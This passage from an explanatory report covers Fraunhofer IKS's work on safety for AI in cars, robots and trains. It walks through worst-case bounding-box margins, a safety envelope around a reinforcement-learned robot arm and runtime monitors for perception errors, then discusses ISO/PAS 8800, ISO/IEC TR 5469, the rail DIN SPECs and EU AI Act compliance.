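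Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, replaced the measured enlargement with a worst-case calculation. They assume that the intersection over union of the predicted and true boxes is always at least α. Let the true box be r times as wide as the overlap and s times as high. The two boxes together cover at least the area of the true box, so r × s can be at most 1/α. Neither r nor s can be less than 1, which means r is at most 1/α too. The true box can therefore stick out on one side by at most (1/α − 1) times the width of the overlap, and the overlap is never wider than the predicted box. The software can't know which side is short, so it adds this margin to both. That multiplies the width by

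k = 1 + 2(1/α − 1) = (2 − α)/α

and the same factor applies to the height.

If a person's true box is 100 pixels wide, and the predicted box has the correct height and left edge but is only 80 pixels wide, α is 0.8. The missing 20 pixels are 25 percent of the predicted width. Adding 25 percent on each side makes the box 120 pixels wide, 1.5 times its predicted width, and it just reaches the person's right edge. With α at 0.5, the predicted box would be 50 pixels wide and would need another 100 percent on each side, which would make it three times as wide.

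The guarantee holds only if the detector has found the person, the boxes are upright rectangles, and the overlap is always at least α. Schuster and colleagues point out that their calculation, unlike the measured version, doesn't assume that the training data represent conditions on the road. That is true of the geometry, but a developer who wants to claim that the overlap is always at least 0.8 must in practice get that number from test data.

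In a trial with simulated images of cars, the worst case was rare but plausible. For boxes with an overlap of at least 0.8, the calculation requires widening by a factor of 1.5. The largest factor any car needed was 1.44, and the average was 1.04. For an overlap of at least 0.5, the calculation requires a factor of 3, while the largest needed was 2.26 and the average was 1.08. A box three times as wide as a car would often block the next lane too, so with a weak detector the car stays safe but becomes considerably less useful.

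The path planner can provide part of the margin if it already keeps a distance from every box. This helps little for large vehicles. For the largest car that German law allows, seen diagonally, a buffer of 50 centimetres reduces the enlargement factor only from 3 to 2.87. But if the overlap is always at least 0.9, a buffer of 82 centimetres is enough without enlarging the boxes.

### A robot arm in an envelope

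Bigger boxes deal with one known type of error. The institute developed the AI Safety Envelope for AI functions that can fail in many ways. It surrounds the function with protective, monitoring and checking measures. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a trial for the Japanese technology company Hitachi between August 2024 and March 2025. The design follows an approach from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety.

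A simulated robot arm had to move a cube to a target position without hitting a worker, who entered the shared workspace in different ways. The arm had learned to plan its movements through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards for good results. This training does not guarantee what the arm will do next. The researchers started from a general list of AI risk factors, identified those that mattered for this arm, and chose measures to reduce each risk while the arm was running. In a workspace like this, such measures might include limiting the arm's speed, monitoring for worker positions that never came up in training, and rejecting planned movements that pass too close to a person.

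They then ran 10,000 test scenarios and recorded how many ended safely and how many ended with the cube in place. Each measure raised the safety rate, and combining them raised it further. The institute takes this as a sign that the measures address different risks. That is plausible, but any measure that stops the arm more often will tend to make it safer, and the envelope did sometimes intervene when the arm would have finished safely. As a result, the arm completed fewer tasks, a loss of productivity the institute considers acceptable.

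Its project description gives neither rate. An improvement from 90 to 95 percent would be very different from an improvement from 99.9 to 99.99 percent, and the same is true of the lost tasks. Kreutz, Beck and colleagues, a team of three researchers from the institute and one from Hitachi, report on the same kind of use case and conclude that the measures are effective in simulation, but real workers may well move in ways the 10,000 scenarios did not include.

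The institute recently extended its services to AI agents, software that carries out tasks with some independence. Fraunhofer IKS (2026) announced that it would use the SPS automation fair in Nuremberg in November 2026 to show companies how to integrate agents safely and keep them under control. The announcement doesn't describe a method or test results, so this work can't yet be compared with the robot study.

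### Adjusting to the risk

An envelope with fixed limits must be strict enough for the worst situation, so it is too strict for most others. Dynamic risk management, the approach behind much of Trapp's work on resilience, adjusts the limits as the situation changes.

Suppose a shuttle's detector finds people reliably at 30 metres in clear weather but only at 12 metres in fog. The shuttle needs one second to react and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, so at v metres per second it stops within v + v²/8 metres. In clear weather it can drive at 43 kilometres an hour and still stop in time. In fog it has to slow down to about 24. A shuttle that always assumed fog would be just as safe, but its trips in clear weather would take almost twice as long.

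A real system must account for more than visibility. Risk depends on how likely a collision is and how severe it would be, which in turn depend on speed, who is nearby and how reliable the car's perception is. Henne and colleagues outline a design for automated cars that builds on a 2018 paper by Weiß, Trapp and two others. Each stage of perception passes on an estimate of its uncertainty, and the surrounding safety system selects which information to use and how to respond. If the safety system detects a fault, it cuts off the AI and switches to a simpler, verified fallback.

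The institute also applies the idea over longer periods, to whole fleets. In *Continuous Safety Assurance for AI-based Driving Functions*, it offers to generate monitors automatically from a formal version of the safety argument. For instance, if the argument assumes that the detector loses track of a pedestrian in at most one frame out of fifty, a monitor would count the lost frames. Unusual values would trigger early countermeasures, and the car would save the data so that developers could find the cause, send out an update and revise the assurance case, which would help keep its evidence up to date. However, the institute presents this as a service for customers and gives no results from a fleet.

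These monitors can only check assumptions that somebody has written down, and the failed proof about pedestrian boxes shows how easily people can leave one out. Some written assumptions are also hard to check. For example, a car can't count the pedestrians it has missed unless another sensor detects them or somebody finds them later in the recordings.

The monitor can be wrong too, so engineers have to assure it as well. Henne and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that a safety supervisor is possible only if the network's uncertainty estimates are reliable enough. It might look as if every monitor then needs another monitor, but it doesn't have to be perfect to be useful:

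Pr[undetected error] = Pr[model wrong] × Pr[no alarm | model wrong]

In the CIFAR-10 test, the network was wrong on about 12 percent of the images and the threshold let through about one in six of those errors, leaving undetected errors on 2 percent of all images. The share of errors that get through is the harder figure to establish, because engineers have to measure it on the model's actual errors, in the conditions where those errors occur. If fog blinds a camera that both the detector and the monitor use, the monitor may miss most of the errors, even if it worked well in clear weather. A separate laser scanner that stops the shuttle whenever anything comes too close is less likely to fail along with the detector and is much easier to verify, but it will also stop the shuttle for harmless objects such as a plastic bag.

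## What has the institute contributed to standards and AI Act compliance?

The institute has helped write some of the safety standards for cars and trains, and it advises companies on how to follow them and the EU's AI Act. The standards give companies a shared starting point for agreeing on safety evidence. For example, when a car maker buys a pedestrian detector, it has to agree with the supplier on what evidence the supplier will deliver, and an authority may later ask to see it.

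### A specification for AI in cars

The best known of these documents is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in December 2024. PAS stands for publicly available specification, a type of document ISO uses when an industry needs guidance sooner than a full international standard could provide it. A PAS requires less agreement among national standards bodies, and ISO has to turn it into a standard or withdraw it within six years. Despite the name, the 172-page document isn't free, and ISO sells it for 227 Swiss francs.

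The specification applies to AI in the safety-related electrical and electronic systems of mass-produced road vehicles, except mopeds. It focuses on machine learning but doesn't detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. It adapts ISO 26262 to address broken hardware and programming errors, and extends ISO 21448 to address failures in systems that work as built, such as a detector missing a wheelchair user. It also covers some functions that ISO 21448 leaves out because they don't depend on awareness of the surroundings, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance.

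The engineers responsible for the whole car still do the hazard analysis, identifying how the car could harm people, and pass safety requirements to the AI team. The specification describes the AI team's work from there. Zeller and Schnitzer divide the specification's lifecycle into four phases: choosing the AI approach and designing the system, specifying and collecting data, analysing safety, and verification and validation. Each phase produces evidence for an assurance argument. Other clauses cover the initial requirements and the safety measures used once the car is on the road.

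Much of this resembles the argument structure that Burton and Herd published in 2023, which has five claims for engineers to defend. The table compares the two and gives examples for a pedestrian detector.

| Claim in Burton and Herd's structure | Corresponding part of ISO/PAS 8800 | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements are complete | Derivation of AI safety requirements | Decide how much of a person must be visible before the detector has to find them |
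| The data is good enough | Dataset lifecycle | Check whether the images include wheelchair users |
| The design suits the task | Choice of AI technology, architecture and development measures | Add a laser scanner |
| The tests show the required performance | Verification and validation | Measure the miss rate at dusk |
| Somebody will catch later problems | Measures during operation | Collect data from cars in use and retrain the model |

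Burton was leading the ISO group when that paper appeared, so ideas may have travelled in both directions.

The dataset lifecycle starts with a safety analysis, in which engineers identify how flaws in the data could lead to dangerous outputs. They then write requirements for the data, for example that it must show wheelchair users in every lighting condition. In the usual engineering sense, verification checks whether the collected images meet those requirements, and validation checks whether the requirements were the right ones. A dataset can pass verification but fail validation if, for example, the requirements left out people on electric scooters.

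The assurance argument brings the evidence together. The specification explains how to set out the argument's context, which categories of evidence to use, how to combine numerical targets with qualitative reasoning, and how to evaluate the result. An annex contains an example structure. Developers also have to re-evaluate the argument periodically while the cars are in use.

### Who deserves the credit

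Burton headed the ISO expert group while he was at the institute, according to Fraunhofer IKS's *Portrait of Simon Burton*. In July 2024, after his move, the University of York described him as the group's convenor and the project lead for the specification. The specification appeared in December 2024, and UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* credits industry and academic experts from 17 countries with developing it.

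Fraunhofer IKS's *AI regulation and AI standardization* says the international group worked "under the auspices of Fraunhofer IKS". This overstates the institute's role, because the group belongs to an ISO subcommittee and its experts act in a personal capacity under ISO's rules. A convenor runs the meetings and steers the draft towards agreement but can't dictate the text.

The institute employed the convenor during part of the drafting, and he was researching the same questions there. The specification is not the institute's own product, and because ISO doesn't attribute passages to individuals, an outsider can't tell how much of the wording came from the institute.

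### Requirements without numbers

ISO/PAS 8800 does not set requirements such as a minimum detection rate for pedestrians. Zeller and Schnitzer criticise it for describing how to develop an assurance argument without specifying the AI safety requirements that a system must fulfil. ISO acknowledges the omission in the introduction, saying that applications vary too widely and the technology changes too quickly for detailed requirements. It therefore offers principles that each project uses to build its own argument.

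Zeller and Schnitzer make a good argument for this approach. They point out that fog and heavy rain matter greatly for a driverless regional train but generally not for a vehicle inside a factory. A universal threshold for robustness in fog would be pointless in the factory and might still be too low for the railway.

But the criticism matters in practice, because two suppliers could follow the same specification and end up with very different miss rates, each with a written justification. Their customers would need enough expertise to tell a good justification from a bad one. Even the safe.trAIn partners, who had plenty of expertise, finished without thresholds for their metrics.

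Worked examples with real values could help without imposing one number on everyone. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* lists an ISO project, begun on 2 June 2026, for such a technical report. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering* describes a research project on automated driving in which the institute is working on the same problem. The institute co-leads the project's work on deriving safety requirements and acceptance criteria from standards.

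ISO also plans to revise the specification itself. On 16 March 2026, it abandoned a proposed second part, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2: General requirements*. The proposal had the same scope as the existing document, so ISO may only have been reorganising the work. A full standard could take until the end of the decade. *AI-Enabled Road Vehicles*, GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a document from the United Nations body that hosts international talks on vehicle rules, describes a proposed "ISO 8800 (2029)" that would connect general AI standards with the needs of the car industry.

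### Sorting AI by its task and its difficulty

ISO/IEC TR 5469, from January 2024, covers AI in safety functions in any industry and classifies AI in two ways. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements.

The usage level describes what the AI does. At levels A1 and A2, the AI is part of a safety-related system, which can act on the AI's output automatically at A1 but not at A2. The B levels are for AI that engineers use only as a development tool. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and at level D, the engineers have separated the two well enough to rule out such effects.

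The technology class describes how far engineers can rely on established methods. For Class I, existing safety standards are enough. For Class II they aren't, but engineers can identify other methods that provide the required properties. For Class III, nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods.

In the institute's simulated robot workspace, a neural network that detects the worker and stops the arm would be at level A1. The learned planner that moves the arm would more likely be at level C, because it delivers the cube while other measures protect the worker. The planner still needs attention, because the more often it makes dangerous movements, the more often those measures have to work.

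The report describes architectures for cases where engineers can't show that the AI itself is safe enough. To limit the damage, a simpler function can supervise the AI, restrict what it does or take over from it. The institute says that its AI Safety Envelope applies this part of the report, which is different from having helped to write it. ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC, have been working on a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to turn the guidance into requirements.

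### Leading the work on railways

The institute has a stronger claim to leadership on railways. safe.trAIn produced two specifications with DIN, Germany's standards institute, and DKE, its counterpart for electrical engineering. A DIN SPEC is quicker to produce and less demanding than a full standard. As DIN (2024) explains, anyone can initiate one, a small consortium writes it, and it can be published within a few months. DIN checks that it doesn't conflict with existing standards.

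DIN DKE SPEC 99004, dated May 2025, explains how to specify an operational design domain (ODD) for rail. Weiß and colleagues report that Fraunhofer initiated it, helped draw up the business plan, chaired the international team and saw the document through to publication. "Fraunhofer" here covers both IKS and IAIS, but IKS probably did most of this work, since Fraunhofer IKS's *AI Act and High-Risk Systems* lists the ODD among the institute's main topics in safe.trAIn.

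The team started from the project's taxonomy, an ordered list of the conditions a train might meet. Without one, a train maker might write "bad weather" and leave the developers to guess whether that includes freezing fog. The specification also describes how to use the operational design domain (ODD) during development. In safe.trAIn, Fraunhofer used a software workbench that links taxonomy entries to labels in the training data and shows where they overlap. If the ODD includes snow but no image is labelled as snow, engineers can see that they either lack the images or haven't labelled them.

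Fraunhofer played a smaller part in DIN DKE SPEC 99002, which defines terms for AI in railway applications. It organised the subgroup on fully automated driving and the operational design domain (ODD). VDE's *Putting safe AI on the rails* (2025) explains that manufacturers, operators, certifiers and approval bodies need common terms to work together. The work is modest but useful, because a certifier who understands "ODD" differently from the manufacturer may approve a train for conditions its developers never considered.

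Fraunhofer drafted the scope for a third specification, on the harder problem of how AI, safety and railway experts should together choose metrics for a safety case. It held a workshop with DIN and VDE, the electrical engineering association, to work out who would use the document. The project then dropped the specification because important partners lacked the resources and other standardisation topics had priority. safe.trAIn therefore produced a common way to describe where a train may run, but no agreed process for choosing measurements to show that the train's AI is safe there.

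### From the AI Act to evidence

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses and, among those it permits, sets the strictest rules for high-risk AI systems, which include safety components of certain regulated products and listed uses such as border control. The main requirements, in Articles 9 to 15, cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, automatic logs, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These requirements are broad. For example, Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider must show what that means.

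*Navigating the EU AI Act* (Kelly, Zafar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to make these duties checkable, starting from product quality models, which break "quality" down into properties that engineers can assess. The institute's white paper, *The European Artificial Intelligence Act* (Heidemann, Herd and colleagues, 2024), turns the idea into a procedure. It extends a quality model from the standard ISO/IEC 25059 with properties such as transparency and human oversight, and matches each article of the Act to the properties it calls for. It then divides the work among the companies in the supply chain through contracts that state assumptions and guarantees, like those in Burton and Herd's argument. Finally, each company draws its part of the argument in Goal Structuring Notation and attaches its evidence.

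One of the three examples is a robot that inspects components and must stop when a person enters its area. The company that develops the person detector guarantees that its output isn't biased towards any protected attribute. This guarantee matters for safety as well as fairness, because a detector that often misses people with dark skin in poor light could leave the robot moving as they approach.

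The guarantee depends on the training data representing the people described in the ODD, and on the images of each group covering the operating conditions, including lighting. If all the images of dark-skinned workers come from brightly lit rooms, the developer can't honestly give the guarantee and has to ask the data supplier for better images. The contract shows this dependency before anyone installs the robot.

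The guarantee doesn't say how large a difference between groups would count as bias. If the detector misses 1 percent of one group and 1.5 percent of another, the developer and the robot maker could disagree about whether the contract holds. The white paper's medical example, a brain-computer interface, has the same problem because its developer promises "high-quality" heatmaps of the pixels behind each decision. Both are worked examples on paper. They show how to organise the evidence, but an assessor might still reject it.

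Car makers can build on existing safety standards to comply with the AI Act. Zafar, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Existing Road-Vehicle Standards to Address EU AI Act Compliance*, compared the Act's high-risk duties with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and found both agreement and notable gaps. Heidemann and colleagues name Article 9 as a good match, because car engineers already identify risks, reduce them and test the result. Technical documentation under Article 11 is plausibly another, since ISO 26262 requires a structured safety argument that could supply part of it. The match with Article 9 is still incomplete, because the article also covers risks to fundamental rights, which are outside the scope of a standard for malfunctioning electronics.

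Heidemann and colleagues name two gaps, human oversight and transparency. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, and Article 13 requires enough information for them to interpret its output. A car maker could reduce the risk of a collision to an acceptable level and still have little evidence that it complies with either article.

Companies also have to use several safety standards together, but developers lack clear guidance on how ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 interact. *Unified AI-Product Lifecycle Based on Road-Vehicle Safety Standards* (Zafar and Kelly, 2025) combines the three in one lifecycle.

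### How the Act reaches cars, trains and robots

The articles in the white paper don't apply to every machine in the same way. A car needs approval from an authority before it goes on sale, under what the law firm Squire Patton Boggs describes as the type approval regime. The AI Act works through that regime, so its high-risk requirements for AI safety components in cars mostly don't bind the manufacturer directly. The European Commission has to take them into account when it writes detailed rules under vehicle law. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) notes that the specific requirements for driver assistance and automated driving come from such secondary legislation. Trains follow a similar route through EU railway law.

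The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied its high-risk requirements more directly to AI safety components in machinery and medical devices than to those in vehicles. Articles 9 to 15 would therefore have applied directly to the white paper's inspection robot and medical brain-computer interface. Its third example, an automated parking system, would have been subject to whatever requirements the Commission wrote into vehicle law.

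The original deadlines were 2 August 2026 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would move these to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The negotiations also reopened the question of whether machinery should move to the indirect route. Older guides give the original rules, so a robot maker would need to check the current text of the Act for its deadline and route.

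Automotive IQ's *EU AI Act Explained for Automotive* mentions a 2028 deadline for car businesses. For AI in a car's own safety functions, that date matters less than the rules the Commission writes into vehicle law. Automotive IQ also stresses that the Act adds to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and does not replace them. Following ISO/PAS 8800 does not settle whether a company complies with the Act. A company can be presumed to comply if it follows harmonised European standards, but an ISO specification doesn't have that status on its own.

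### Advice and certification

The institute offers companies a course on the AI Act and high-risk systems, and in-house training on machine learning in cars and industrial machines. The car course teaches ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, and Fraunhofer IKS also helps customers build safety cases that follow both. This gives it a commercial interest in ISO/PAS 8800, which one of its directors helped to shape, though that experience is also a good reason to hire the institute.

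Companies should still check the institute's advice against the law. Fraunhofer IKS describes the conformity assessment for high-risk systems as a self-assessment by the provider, which is too simple for many of the machines it studies. Car makers, for example, can't approve their own cars, and the institute's own white paper describes third-party assessment as a requirement for the high-risk category covering regulated products.

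The institute's AI Act services consist of training, workshops and methods for collecting evidence, with no mention of certification. Other organisations do offer certification, such as the German testing company DEKRA (2025), which advertises training, assessment and certification for ISO/PAS 8800. Separating advice from certification is useful because an adviser who helped to write a safety argument is badly placed to judge it. ISO/PAS 8800 sets no minimum detection rate, so a certificate can confirm that a supplier followed the process and made an acceptable argument, but the buyer still has to read that argument to find out how many pedestrians the detector may miss.
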